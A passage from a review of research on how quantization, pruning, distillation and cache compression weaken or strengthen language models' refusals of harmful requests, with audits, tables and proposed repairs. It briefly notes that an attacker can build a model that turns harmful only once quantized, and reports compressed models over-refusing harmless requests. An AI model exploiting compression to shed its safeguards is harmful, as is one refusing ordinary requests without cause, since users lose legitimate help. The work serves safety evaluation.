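In the worst builds, Llama-3.2-1B's judge-scored refusal rate fell from 100 to 62.6 per cent with AWQ and to 55.7 per cent with GPTQ, and Phi-2's fell from 70.0 to 41.9 per cent. These losses are between half and two-thirds the size of those measured by phrase matching, but they are still very large.

Phrase matching can also hide a loss of refusals. It classed only 23.6 per cent of the 8-bit Mistral-7B's replies as refusals, compared with 91.3 per cent under the judge. The largest change under the judge for any AWQ build was 56.8 points. The smaller models' judged refusal rates rule out a change that large in their AWQ builds, so it must have occurred in one of the two larger models, where phrase matching recorded falls of only about 14 and 16 points.

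### Capability scores point to a change of software

BERTScore is a weak measure of capability because it only compares a reply with a reference text. Rounding a model's weights shouldn't make it much better at summarising, yet in the two builds that lost the most refusals, BERTScore rose by over 8 points and overlap with the reference wording rose by more than 25. Banterhearts attributes the gains to degenerate, repetitive output. In the GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B, about 15 per cent of four-word sequences were repeats, compared with less than 1 per cent in the original.

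The quality score came from ordinary tasks, separate from the harmful requests. It therefore can't have improved because the model was writing full answers to harmful requests, which is the explanation Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026) suggests.

Kadadekar checked capability with 285 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and 200 multiple-choice science questions from ARC. The paper doesn't report the scores for each build, but Banterhearts gives them for the five AWQ and GPTQ builds of smaller models on the list.

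| Build | MMLU before | MMLU after | ARC before | ARC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, AWQ | 31.2% | 43.5% | 44.0% | 45.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | 31.2% | 33.3% | 44.0% | 37.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | 54.7% | 63.5% | 70.5% | 70.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GPTQ | 54.7% | 53.0% | 70.5% | 66.5% |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | 38.9% | 54.4% | 8.0% | 71.0% |

Refusal collapsed while most of the capability scores held steady or rose. This is weaker evidence against the general-loss hypothesis than it first appears, because some of the gains are too large to believe. Phi-2's original score of 8 per cent on ARC is far below the roughly 25 per cent expected from guessing, so the scoring program must have failed to recognise most of its answers. Its GPTQ build scored 71 per cent, while its Q4_K_M build, which also has heavily rounded weights, scored 12. Qwen2.5-1.5B's ARC score rose from 37 per cent to 67.5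 with AWQ and 70 with GPTQ, even though its BERTScore fell by about 13 points with both.

A change of software is a more likely cause than rounding. The baselines and all the other GGUF versions ran in Ollama, a program built on llama.cpp, while the AWQ and GPTQ builds ran in the Transformers library. Banterhearts acknowledges that its design can't separate the effect of the format from that of the software.

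The prompt format is one plausible cause. Ollama normally wraps a request in the markers used in a chat model's training, whereas a Transformers script does so only if its author adds that step. Without them, a model may continue the request as text instead of replying as an assistant, which could change the wording of its answers to test questions and make it refuse less. Neither Kadadekar nor Banterhearts says whether the formats matched.

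The missing control is a 16-bit copy of each model running in Transformers. Without it, the results for the seven AWQ and GPTQ builds on the list show that software and quantization together lowered refusal, but not how much of the drop came from quantization.

Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 59.5 per cent of harmful prompts when quantized with AWQ but only 36.4 per cent with GPTQ, as measured by phrase matching. Both builds ran in the same library, so the gap is unlikely to come mainly from software differences. The choice of quantizer therefore seems to matter for this model.

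The other comparison is between GGUF builds and their GGUF baselines. The original Llama-3.2-1B refused 206 of the 220 prompts, and its 3-bit build refused 176, a drop of 13.6 points. A drop that large is unlikely to be chance, but changes in how the model words its refusals could explain part of it, because the judge found no change above 8.2 points in any build of that 3-bit format. At 2 bits, the judge's largest change was 16.4 points. The losses in the GGUF builds are real but much smaller than the headline figures, and they appear mainly at 2 and 3 bits.

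Kadadekar also correlated each quality score with each safety score across the builds of each model. Each of the 36 pairings had a positive correlation in some models and a negative one in others. For example, the correlation between BERTScore and refusal was +0.94 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and −0.69 in Phi-2, which is a good reason not to use BERTScore in place of a safety test. Mixed signs would be expected even if quality and safety were unrelated, because six models would then all have the same sign on a given pairing only about 3 per cent of the time.

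### A screen based on how refusals begin

A model with intact refusal training tends to decline in much the same words each time. Kadadekar used this to build a screen, the Refusal Template Stability Index, for deciding which builds most need a full safety test. It combines the changes in four quantities after compression:

- the share of refusals that start with the model's most common opening
- the share whose opening is unique
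- how evenly the refusals are spread over different openings
- the average length of a refusal

The index is a weighted average of the changes, each scaled from 0 to 1. In the GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B, the share of refusals with the most common opening fell by 33.5 points, the share with a unique opening rose by 40.5 points, and refusals became 68 tokens longer. The build scored 0.43, and scores below 0.10 count as low risk.

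The screen classified 23 of the 45 builds as low-risk and selected all ten builds on the reduced-refusal list for further testing. The share of unique openings alone identified nine of the ten. The change in refusal rate identified only eight, even though a fall in refusal defines the list, probably because the screen calculated that rate from a different set of prompts.

Kadadekar chose the weights using the same 45 builds. Leaving out each build in turn and recalculating gave the same result, but the choice of features and the 0.10 cutoff still came from the full set. Even a screen that catches 72 per cent of dangerous builds on average could plausibly catch ten out of ten. Changing the software could also have affected the openings, and every AWQ and GPTQ build fell outside the low-risk group.

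The index also saves little effort. To calculate it, a developer has to send harmful prompts to both the original model and the quantized build and identify the refusals, which takes most of the effort of measuring refusal directly. The index may still be useful as an early warning, particularly because Kadadekar's measurements inside the models did not distinguish the dangerous builds from the others.

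### Quantization and sampling temperature

Prasad and Pal reached a much milder conclusion about 4-bit AWQ in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (2026). They tested nine chat models from six families at 16 bits, at 8 bits with GPTQ and at 4 bits with AWQ, each at six temperatures between 0 and 1. A panel of six model judges labelled the roughly 322,000 replies, about 2,000 for each combination of model, precision and temperature.

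Attack success, the share of harmful prompts that drew a harmful reply, stayed the same or fell at 4 bits for seven of the nine models. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, the model with the weakest safety before quantization, where attack success rose from 18.5 to 36.0 per cent. This increase would follow from the margin argument if a weakly trained model has many refusals close to the boundary.

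Temperature affected the consistency of decisions more than average attack success. At a temperature of 1, the more vulnerable models made unstable decisions on as many as 53.0 per cent of prompts, even where average attack success changed little. Larsen found the same pattern in a weaker form in Llama 3.1 8B.

Prasad and Pal also asked whether quantization and higher temperature make each other's effects worse. Their interaction index, which is negative when the combined harm is less than the sum of the separate harms, ranged from −0.195 to +0.045. Quantizing a model and raising its temperature therefore doesn't generally cause more harm than that sum.

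A quantized model can have a lower attack success rate without being better at recognising harm. It may refuse more requests of every kind, as Kaya's 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B did, or produce replies too incoherent to be harmful.

### Other languages and social bias

Most of these audits use English prompts. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) adds Korean and Arabic, and compares static with dynamic quantization. A static method fixes the range of a layer's activations in advance, using sample text, while a dynamic method calculates it as the model runs. If the sample is mostly English, a fixed range may fit other languages poorly. Refusals in those languages may also have smaller margins even before quantization, because safety training probably contains fewer examples of such refusals.

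MultiJail, the study's multilingual test, presents harmful instructions in all three languages, so it can separate a general loss of refusal from one that affects Korean or Arabic most. The English tests include 939 requests that a model should decline, with results averaged over three random seeds. However, the open-ended tests contain only harmful requests, so a build that became reluctant to answer anything in Korean would appear safer. The study also uses SafetyBench, which couldn't detect the removal of refusal from Llama.

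Rath and Maliakkal (2026) point out in *Quantization Undoes Alignment* that studies of social bias typically compare the original model with a single quantized version, so the results can't show whether a model declines gradually or fails suddenly below some precision. Their own study covers three chat models at several precisions.

Kadadekar's audit included 198 questions about social groups, and Banterhearts reports how often each build avoided a stereotyped answer. Scores for the Q4_K_M builds of the four smaller models stayed within 3.5 points of the originals. Scores for the GPTQ builds fell by 5.6 to 21.2 points. The AWQ builds ran in the same library as the GPTQ builds, but their score changes ranged from −6.1 to +2.5 points. For Llama-3.2-1B, AWQ removed about two-thirds of the phrase-matched refusals but lowered the bias score by only 6.1 points. A bias score therefore can't replace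 a refusal test, even though both are classed as measures of alignment.

### Why the audits disagree

| Audit | Models and builds | Harmful prompts | Change in safety | Other measurements on the same builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 3 models, quantized or pruned | Eight-part trust benchmark | Little at 4 bits, worse at 3 | Capability |
| Kharinaev and colleagues, first version | 2 models, 10 builds at 4 or 2 bits | 1,067 hard questions, plus XSafety | +0.2 to −8.6 points at 4 bits, −4.0 to −14.7 at 2 bits | Factual accuracy, but no test of refusing harmless requests |
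| Kadadekar, GGUF | 6 models, 34 builds | 220 | Judged refusal within 3 points at 4 bits and above, within 17 at 2 bits | Text similarity, MMLU and ARC, but no test of refusing harmless requests |
| Kadadekar, AWQ and GPTQ | 6 models, 11 builds | 220 | Phrase-matched refusal down 12 to 68 points | As above, but in different software from the baseline |
| Prasad and Pal | 9 models at 8 and 4 bits, six temperatures | About 2,000 replies per combination | Attack success level or lower in 7 of 9 models at 4 bits | None in the main results |

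The three later audits in the table all tested 4-bit AWQ. Kharinaev and colleagues found losses of 2 to 4 points on their hard questions, and Prasad and Pal found no increase in attack success for most models. Only Kadadekar found that refusal fell in every AWQ build, by 14 to 62 points, but that comparison also changed the software. AWQ therefore probably does not destroy refusal in general, though it may have done so in some of Kadadekar's small models.

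Bits per weight explain only part of the difference in refusals between the builds. Q4_K_M uses about 4.85 bits per weight and Banterhearts lists about 4 for its AWQ and GPTQ builds, so the GGUF builds had some advantage. But the 3-bit GGUF builds, at around 3.5 bits, also kept more of their refusals than the worst AWQ and GPTQ builds.

Calibration text is another possible cause. Banterhearts calibrated AWQ and GPTQ on 128 samples of Wikipedia text, which contains no requests to refuse, while its GGUF builds used no calibration text. The extra loss in the AWQ and GPTQ builds would fit the theory that calibration fails to preserve behavior missing from its sample. Earlier warnings were based on a few methods that use no calibration data, so Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) evaluated safety across calibration sets as well as methods in *Assessing Safety Risks and Quantization-aware Safety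 Patching for Quantized Large Language Models*.

The audits also differ in their models and prompts. Kadadekar's models have fewer than 8 billion weights, and three of the four smaller ones are on the list of hidden dangers. Small models may lose more, as they did in the tests of rare words, because they have less spare capacity. The sets of prompts differ in difficulty, so two careful audits of the same build could report different losses.

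### Questions that comparing builds leaves open

Neither Kharinaev's audit nor Kadadekar's measures how often each build refuses harmless requests, so their results can't show whether quantization shifted the threshold for refusal or made the models worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

Capability tests on the same builds help rule out a general loss of capability if the software stays the same, but they are not a matched control, because a model's margins on MMLU questions and on jailbreaks may differ. Banterhearts reports that safety degraded faster than quality in 37 of 45 builds, but this compares points of refusal with points of BERTScore. Refusal can fall from nearly 100 per cent to nearly zero, while the 16-bit versions of the four smaller models all have BERTScores between 0.65 and 0.77.

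Kadadekar also classes a build as a hidden danger if its refusal rate falls by 10 points while quality stays stable, but has no category for a build whose refusal rate rises by that much under the same condition. The list of dangerous builds alone therefore doesn't show how often compression increased refusal.

An audit of ordinary builds provides little evidence about sabotage. Researchers have shown that an attacker can make a model that behaves well at full precision but harmfully once a user quantizes it.

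Even a perfect audit would leave the cause of a change in refusal uncertain. Suppose a 4-bit build's refusal rate falls by 8 points on jailbreaks and stays the same on plain requests. The rounding error might have damaged something specific to refusal, or any disturbance of the same size might have had the same effect. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter has to add random noise of the same size to the original model's weights and compare the results. Kaya introduced this test for chat models' safety behaviour.

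## Audits of pruning, distillation and cache compression

Many audits of pruning, distillation and cache quantization measure bias or toxicity instead of refusal. Bias and toxicity scores can improve just because the model no longer writes coherent text.

### Toxicity and bias after pruning

In *Beyond Perplexity*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) compared pruning with quantization on Llama 2 and Tülu 2, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to follow instructions. They pruned 10 to 60 per cent of the weights with four methods and quantized to 8 or 4 bits with three.

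In one group of tests, the models continued provocative prompts, and classifiers scored the continuations for toxicity and disrespect. Heavier pruning lowered these scores, but only because it made the text incoherent and the classifiers scored broken English as harmless. Magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, reduced the scores almost to zero because the output was no longer language.

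Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the model has to pick from fixed answers. On BBQ, a set of questions about social groups, pruning reduced accuracy sharply and increased the share of stereotyped answers. Pruned models began to differ noticeably from the originals at about 40 per cent sparsity, while quantized models stayed close to the originals on most measures. The original models also had biases between dialects, which remained after compression.

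None of these tests counts refusals, and a model's score on one harm is a poor predictor of its score on another. Fine-tuning cut Tülu 2's toxicity almost to zero, but its bias score on BBQ was slightly higher than Llama 2's (8.4 against 7.2 for the 13-billion-parameter models).

Rath and Maliakkal tested more recent chat models on BBQ questions where the correct answer is always "unknown". Their main pruning method, Wanda, scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical strength of its input activations on a sample of web text, then removes the lowest-scoring weights. The table shows its effect at 50 per cent sparsity.

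| Model | Perplexity | Stereotyped answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.37 → 4.52 | 28.2% → 51.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 4.44 → 5.66 | 14.9% → 14.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 8.94 → 13.10 | 6.5% → 6.5% |

Someone screening the builds by perplexity would have accepted the one whose bias nearly doubled and doubted the two whose bias hardly changed. At this sparsity, only Mistral fits the paper's conclusion that the methods which best preserve language ability amplify bias most. In Phi-3.5-mini, magnitude pruning raised stereotyped answers to about a third of all answers in every category, the rate expected from guessing, while Wanda did much less damage.

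### Refusals after light pruning

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, measured refusal directly. They removed the smallest 10 or 20 per cent of the weights from six chat models and sent each model 100 harmful prompts. They conclude that compression systematically degrades safety. Their most striking example is Llama-3.2-1B, which at 20 per cent sparsity complied with 14 prompts it had previously refused.

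They also report how many prompts changed label in either direction, so the number of new refusals follows by subtraction. At 20 per cent sparsity the results were:

| Model | Refusals lost | Refusals gained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 14 | 10 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 10 | 12 |
| Mistral-7B | 7 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 | 4 |
| All six | 44 | 40 |

At 10 per cent sparsity, the six models together lost 28 refusals and gained 35. No model had a statistically significant net shift at either sparsity level. Light pruning therefore changed many refusal decisions in both directions, especially in the smallest models, but caused no clear overall loss of refusal. The fragile-input hypothesis predicts this pattern for decisions with small margins.

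Li and colleagues labelled replies by matching them against a list of phrases that includes "sorry", "illegal" and "dangerous", so a full answer with a warning attached would count as a refusal. They used no harmless prompts.

### What a small set of safety weights implies

Some researchers prune a model to find out which weights its refusals depend on. Wei and colleagues reported in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) that removing a small, targeted share of a chat model's weights can disable much of its refusal behaviour while leaving most other abilities intact.

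Ordinary pruning won't necessarily do the same. Suppose 20,000 of a million weights matter for refusal. Removing 20 per cent of the million at random would take out about 4,000 of them, the same share as of any other group. A pruning method would remove a larger share only if it scored them unusually low. Magnitude pruning would do so if the weights are small. Wanda would also do so if their input activations are weak on the sample text, which is plausible when the sample contains no harmful requests.

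Li and colleagues attribute the lost refusals to the removal of small weights that refusal depends on. Their experiment didn't test this explanation, and the nearly equal gains and losses in refusals are little evidence that magnitude pruning at up to 20 per cent disproportionately removes those weights.

### Pruning that makes models refuse more

Pruning can also increase refusal. In *Pruning for Protection*, Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) put 225 harmful tasks into ten jailbreak templates and sent the resulting 2,250 prompts to three chat models. They used Wanda to prune only the attention layers. These layers hold roughly a third of Llama 2 7B's weights, so 20 per cent sparsity there removes about 6 per cent of the model's weights.

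At that level, Llama 2's refusal rate rose by an average of 8.5 per cent across five categories of harm, but at 30 per cent it fell below its original value. Vicuna improved moderately, while Mistral, the least resistant of the three to begin with, barely changed.

Hasan and colleagues suggest that light pruning makes a model less easily distracted by the story surrounding a request. In the pruned Llama 2, the words of the harmful task attended more to one another and less to the jailbreak template. Both this effect and refusal peaked at 20 per cent sparsity.

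Two further tests add little evidence. Refusals rose only from 5,699 to 5,706 out of 5,720 when the same templates were filled with requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. An automated attack on ten requests succeeded four times against the original model, never at 30 per cent sparsity, and four times at 40 per cent. The paper reports a p-value of 0.03 for the result at 30 per cent, but Fisher's exact test, which suits such small samples better, gives 0.09.

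The study did not test harmless requests, so the pruned Llama 2 may simply have become more likely to refuse in general. Its scores on knowledge and reasoning tests stayed close to the original's, but those tests don't include innocent questions that sound dangerous.

Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, did measure this. They pruned weights that contribute more to unsafe replies than to safe ones:

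1. They collected safe and unsafe replies from the model itself.
2. They gave each weight a Wanda-style score on each set, using only the activations from the reply, and divided the unsafe score by the safe one.
3. They removed 10 per cent of the weights in the component with the highest scores, recalculated, and repeated until at least 3 per cent of all weights were gone. The best version tried several sequences of components and kept the most promising.

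| Model | Unsafe replies to harmful requests | Harmless requests refused | Usefulness (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 22.8% → 1.2% | 22.7% → 46.0% | 8.07 → 7.13 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 24.2% → 4.3% | 17.7% → 25.3% | 8.78 → 7.67 |
| Mistral-Small (23B) | 15.8% → 3.8% | 16.3% → 24.3% | 8.90 → 8.06 |

Refusals of harmless requests rose in all three models and doubled in Mistral-7B. If every safe reply to a harmful request counts as a refusal, Mistral-7B's discriminability, d′, rises from about 1.5 to 2.4, while its criterion falls from 0 to about −1.1. By this rough measure, the pruned model refuses more readily but also separates harmful from harmless requests better, so a threshold shift alone doesn't explain the whole result. The estimate of d′ is too high if some of the "safe" replies were merely incoherent.

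The choice of weights mattered a great deal. When Si and colleagues pruned 3 per cent uniformly from every component in one pass, unsafe replies fell only to 11.2 per cent and the usefulness score dropped sharply to 2.70. Their method is a safety treatment rather than a form of compression, since removing 3 per cent of the weights barely shrinks the model. But it shows that pruning can increase or decrease refusal, depending on which weights are removed.

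### Pruning, quantization and distillation compared

Most audits test only one kind of compression, but *UNICOMP*, by von Rad, Cao and Geiger, ran the same tests on all three, using Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Its safety score averages resistance to jailbreaks, refusal of misuse and avoidance of needless refusals, each as a percentage of the original model's result. The table gives the scores for models compressed each way. SparseGPT is a pruning method that adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for those it removes.

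| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda, 50% pruned | 100.7 | 76.7 |
| SparseGPT, 50% pruned | 100.9 | 78.3 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 98.0 | 93.1 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 84.4 | 86.8 |
| Distillation | 86.4 and 84.2 | 71.9 |

Safety and capability did not fall together. After pruning with Wanda, Llama kept its full safety score, but its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 76.8 to 19.5 per cent. Qwen lost nearly a quarter of its safety score, while its accuracy on the same problems fell only from 86.7 to 75.8 per cent.

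Across 17 builds, the rank correlation between retained capability and retained safety was −0.04. The general-loss hypothesis predicts a clearly positive correlation, so this is evidence against its simplest form. With so few builds, though, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.45.

The averaging also means that a build could refuse more jailbreaks and more harmless questions yet keep the same score. A badly damaged model may gain points because it can no longer give usable harmful instructions. This might explain why a more restrictive form of pruning left Qwen with much less mathematical ability (39.4 per cent) but a higher safety score (89.3).

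Pruning with 2:4 sparsity sets two of every four consecutive weights to zero, a pattern that lets some processors run the model faster. Pruning without a fixed pattern has little practical benefit on ordinary hardware, partly because the zeros take up as much space as the weights they replaced. Von Rad and colleagues found that a half-pruned Llama still took up 14.96 GB and ran at almost the same speed. Rath and Maliakkal also found no saving in storage or time on Apple computers.

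### What distilled students inherit

Von Rad and colleagues tested three distilled models. Two are Minitron models, which NVIDIA made by cutting Llama-3.1-8B to about half its size and then training what was left to imitate the original. The cuts removed either whole layers or part of every layer. The third, Low-Rank Clone, is a 4-billion-weight student of Qwen2.5-7B, made by compressing the teacher's weights more gradually during training.

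The Minitron models kept 92 and 95 per cent of the teacher's performance on knowledge tests and about 85 per cent of its safety score. They kept less than half of its ability to follow detailed instructions, so the lost safety may be part of a wider loss of chat behaviour. Low-Rank Clone suggests more strongly a loss specific to safety, because it kept 91 per cent of instruction following but had the lowest safety score of any Qwen build. But it also lost over 40 per cent of its teacher's reasoning performance, and recognising disguised harmful requests can take some reasoning.

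These results show that a student can match its teacher's knowledge without matching its safety. They don't establish that too few refusals in the training data caused the gap. All three students started from their teacher's weights, so they may have inherited some refusal behavior directly and lost some when the developers shrank the model.

Training data can contain many refusals even if they make up a small share of it. Low-Rank Clone trained on about 20 billion tokens. If only one token in 10,000 belonged to a refusal, and refusals averaged 100 tokens, the data would have contained 20,000 refusals. A direct test would distil several students from one teacher, vary only the number of refusals in the training data, and measure the students' responses to harmful and harmless requests.

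Models distilled from a larger model's written-out reasoning need the same test, especially if their training examples are mostly mathematics and code. *UNICOMP* includes distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, but it uses them to study how further compression affects capability, not whether they inherited the original model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

### Refusals with a quantized cache

Xu and colleagues at Stanford and Caltech tested cache compression on eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights. They kept the weights at 16 bits and rounded only the cached keys and values. Of their 1,894 prompts, 903 came from three sets of mainly harmful requests, 450 came from XSTest, which mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound alarming, and 541 tested instruction following.

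With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B lost 15.2 per cent of its refusals on AdvBench, but new refusals on other prompts offset most of the loss. Its overall refusal rate fell only from 63.1 to 61.9 per cent, which implies that about 50 refusals disappeared and 44 new ones appeared. The evidence of a loss is clearer for other models.

| Model and cache | Perplexity | Harmful requests refused (AdvBench) | Harmless requests refused (XSTest) |
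|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 5.22 → 5.37 | 63.1% → 61.9% | 7.2% → 6.8% |
| Yi-1.5-9B, 3-bit | 5.30 → 6.66 | 91.9% → 74.6% | 2.0% → 2.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 3-bit | 7.73 → 11.72 | 99.0% → 98.3% | 16.4% → 20.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 3-bit | 6.43 → 30.96 | 93.1% → 96.3% | 7.6% → 30.4% |
| DeepSeek-7B, 3-bit | 6.86 → 62.12 | 93.8% → 47.7% | 17.2% → 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit | 6.52 → 44,985 | 99.0% → 10.0% | 4.8% → 97.2% |

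Yi-1.5-9B is the most worrying case. Its perplexity rose by only about a quarter, but it refused far fewer harmful requests and no more harmless ones. Llama's perplexity nearly quintupled, yet it refused slightly more harmful requests and four times as many harmless ones, roughly as it would if its refusal threshold had shifted. DeepSeek became worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

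Qwen2.5-7B had plainly broken down, and any perplexity check would have caught it. The share of instructions it followed exactly fell from 69.5 to 16.6 per cent. Its refusal figures are also hard to reconcile, because the classifier labelled the same build as complying with nine in ten harmful requests and refusing nearly all the harmless ones. The classifier may be unreliable on text this damaged.

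Xu and colleagues conclude that no bit-width is safe for every model. Refusals began to collapse at 6 bits in Qwen2.5-7B but only at 2 bits in Gemma-2-9B. At 2 bits, nine of the eleven models lost over 80 per cent of their AdvBench refusals. Larger size gave some protection. Qwen2.5-72B lost 1.2 per cent of its refusals at 3 bits, but 98.4 per cent at 2 bits.

Eight-bit caches with evenly spaced values were close to safe, and no model lost more than 3.2 per cent of its AdvBench refusals. But "8-bit" can also mean a floating-point format, whose values are unevenly spaced. With one such format in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, Qwen2.5-7B's refusals fell from 99 to 69 out of 100. With a more precise 8-bit format, they fell only to 93.

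### How one large channel can erase a small one

The proposed mechanism starts with a few outlier channels (positions in the key or value vector) whose values vary over a much wider range than the rest. If the whole layer shares one scale, the widest channel makes the rounding coarser for all the others, as one large weight does for its group.

Suppose an outlier channel ranges from 0 to 70, and a channel that helps to trigger refusal ranges from 0 to 2. If they share a scale, the eight levels of a 3-bit cache are 10 apart, so every value in the refusal channel rounds to 0. With its own scale, the refusal channel would have levels about 0.29 apart and keep most of its detail.

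Average squared error is proportional to the square of the step. If R is the widest range in the layer and R_c the range of refusal channel c, giving each channel its own scale removes this share of the squared error in the refusal channels:

$$1-\frac{\operatorname{mean}(R_c^2)}{R^2}.$$

In the example, the share is 99.9 per cent. But if the refusal channels are outliers, with ranges at least 90 per cent of the widest channel's range, separate scales remove at most 19 per cent.

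In eight of the nine main models, quantizing only the keys accounted for at least 76 per cent of the lost refusals. Keys determine how much attention each earlier token gets, so errors in them can shift attention away from the part of a request that makes it harmful.

This mechanism could make any weak signal disappear, not only refusal. Xu and colleagues use a further calculation to argue that refusal is especially vulnerable. If rounding noise is equally strong in every direction, and the refusal directions carry 1 per cent of the average signal energy, their signal-to-noise ratio is 100 times worse than the model's as a whole. The paper's claim that safety features are 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable follows from an assumed energy share of 0.1 to 1 per cent. A direct test of selective loss would compare refusal with an unrelated distinction whose signal is equally weak.

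### Three failure modes and their repairs

To choose a repair, Xu and colleagues first quantize one layer's cache at a time to 3 bits and find the layer where this removes the most refusals. At that layer, they compare a single shared scale with a separate scale for each channel. The percentage of lost refusals that separate scales prevent is the model's per-channel reduction, or PCR. They then distinguish three ways in which refusal can fail:

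- **Outliers crush the refusal channels.** PCR is high, and the repair is to give each group of 64 channels its own scale. Gemma-2-9B, with a PCR of 100 per cent, is the clearest example.
- **The refusal channels are outliers themselves.** PCR is low because finer scales can't help much, so the repair is to keep the most sensitive layers at 16 bits.
- **Refusal depends on many layers.** Small errors add up, and repairing one layer achieves little. In Yi-1.5-9B, 33 of the 48 layers each removed over 10 per cent of refusals when quantized alone.

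There is little evidence for the second mode. The procedure defines a low PCR as below 30 per cent, but the lowest value among the eleven models is 50 per cent. Qwen2.5-7B, at 54.5 per cent, serves as the nearest example. Quantizing only its first layer removed 68.8 per cent of its refusals.

A test with rotation gives the outlier account some support. Rotation mixes the channels before rounding, which spreads large values across them. With a 2-bit cache, it cut Gemma's lost refusals from 91.7 per cent to zero but increased Qwen's from 80.2 to 92.4 per cent. PCR did less well at predicting how much a model would benefit from KIVI, an existing cache quantizer with finer scales. DeepSeek-7B has a PCR of 87.5 per cent, but at 2 bits KIVI prevented only 22 per cent of its lost refusals.

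The repairs themselves often worked well. These figures are for AdvBench, at a cache precision where each model had started to lose refusals.

| Model and cache | Repair | Refusals lost | Extra cache memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit | First 2 layers at 16 bits | 90.3% → 1.9% | 7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 2-bit | A scale per 64 channels | 91.8% → 2.7% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-7B, 3-bit | A scale per 64 channels | 51.6% → 7.6% | 3% |
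| Phi-3.5-mini, 3-bit | First 15 layers at 16 bits | 43.8% → 6.9% | 47% |
| Yi-1.5-9B, 3-bit | A scale per 64 channels | 19.9% → 5.4% | 3% |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | A scale per 64 channels | 15.2% → 7.3% | 3% |

The best repairs recovered about 97 per cent of the lost refusals, but the one for Mistral recovered 52 per cent. Choosing a repair takes about 35 minutes on a graphics processor and requires no retraining. The repaired caches slow the model by less than 1 per cent. The recommended repair recovered 97.2 per cent of lost refusals on OLMo-2-7B, which is from a model family the researchers had not used to develop the procedure.

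The recovery figures count only harmful requests that the original model refused, so a repair that made a model refuse everything would score 100 per cent. The repairs here are unlikely to have done that, because finer scales and 16-bit layers bring the cache closer to the original for every kind of input. For the same reason, a successful repair isn't evidence that the damage was specific to refusal. In Qwen and Gemma, the unrepaired caches had also ruined the models' ability to predict ordinary text.

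## Experiments comparing rounding error with random noise

When a 4-bit build refuses more or less often than the original model, the model might have a tendency to shift in that direction under any disturbance as large as the rounding error. Or the change might depend on the particular errors one quantizer made. If the model has such a tendency, developers can use a test of one 4-bit build to predict roughly how the next will behave. Otherwise, the next build of the same model could shift in the opposite direction.

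Kaya designed an experiment on Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B to separate these explanations. Unlike Razan and Shivam, Kaya judged whole replies and built several controls from the real rounding error. Kaya also fixed the main tests and decision rules before collecting their data, but recorded them in a private repository rather than a public registry.

### Establishing that anything changed

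The experiment has two settings. In one, Kaya supplied the start of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests and measured how often the models then produced harmful content. In the other, the models received 400 jailbreak prompts and began their own replies.

Running the same 16-bit weights twice gave identical text every time. An 8-bit build, which predicts text almost as well as the original, gave the same reply as the original to only 8, 35 and 7 per cent of requests in the first setting. The judge's label changed on 9.6, 10.1 and 3.0 per cent of them, but the net shifts were +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 percentage points, none of them significant. Kaya attributes this to many of the replies being close to the boundary between complying and refusing, where a tiny disturbance can change an early word and so change whether the rest of the reply complies or refuses.

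The 8-bit build is a useful baseline, but it still disturbs the model slightly. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* reports that 8-bit GGUF builds of two decision models changed about 1 per cent of answers, while ordinary variation in the same software changed none.

The table shows the net shifts for Kaya's default 4-bit builds, in percentage points.

| Test | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
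|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content after a supplied start | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Compliance with jailbreak prompts | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only the +6.2 and −10.3 changes are significant after correction for multiple tests. In Qwen2.5-3B, 68 replies became harmful and 33 stopped being harmful. In Llama, the 4-bit build complied with 13 prompts the original had refused and refused 54 the original had answered. Llama's 8-bit build shifted by only −1.3 points.

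Kaya had first noticed the jailbreak effects on a separate set of 200 prompts, where Llama shifted by −14.5 points and Qwen3-4B by +10.0. Both effects were smaller on the 400 new prompts, and the one in Qwen3-4B was no longer statistically significant.

A general loss of ability doesn't explain these results well. At 4 bits, Llama lost the least likelihood of the three models (equivalent to a rise in perplexity of about 4 per cent) but had the largest shift. MXFP4 lost more likelihood than any other format in every model, but it left Qwen2.5-3B's behaviour after a supplied start almost unchanged (−0.7 points). However, Kaya ran no benchmark of ordinary tasks, which might have ranked the builds differently.

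### Errors of the same size in other patterns

In the two models that showed a shift, Kaya then replaced the rounding errors with other errors as controls. The table shows these controls applied to the four weights from the worked example, 0.12, −0.53, 0.31 and 0.70.

| Control | Errors | Resulting weights |
|---|---|---|
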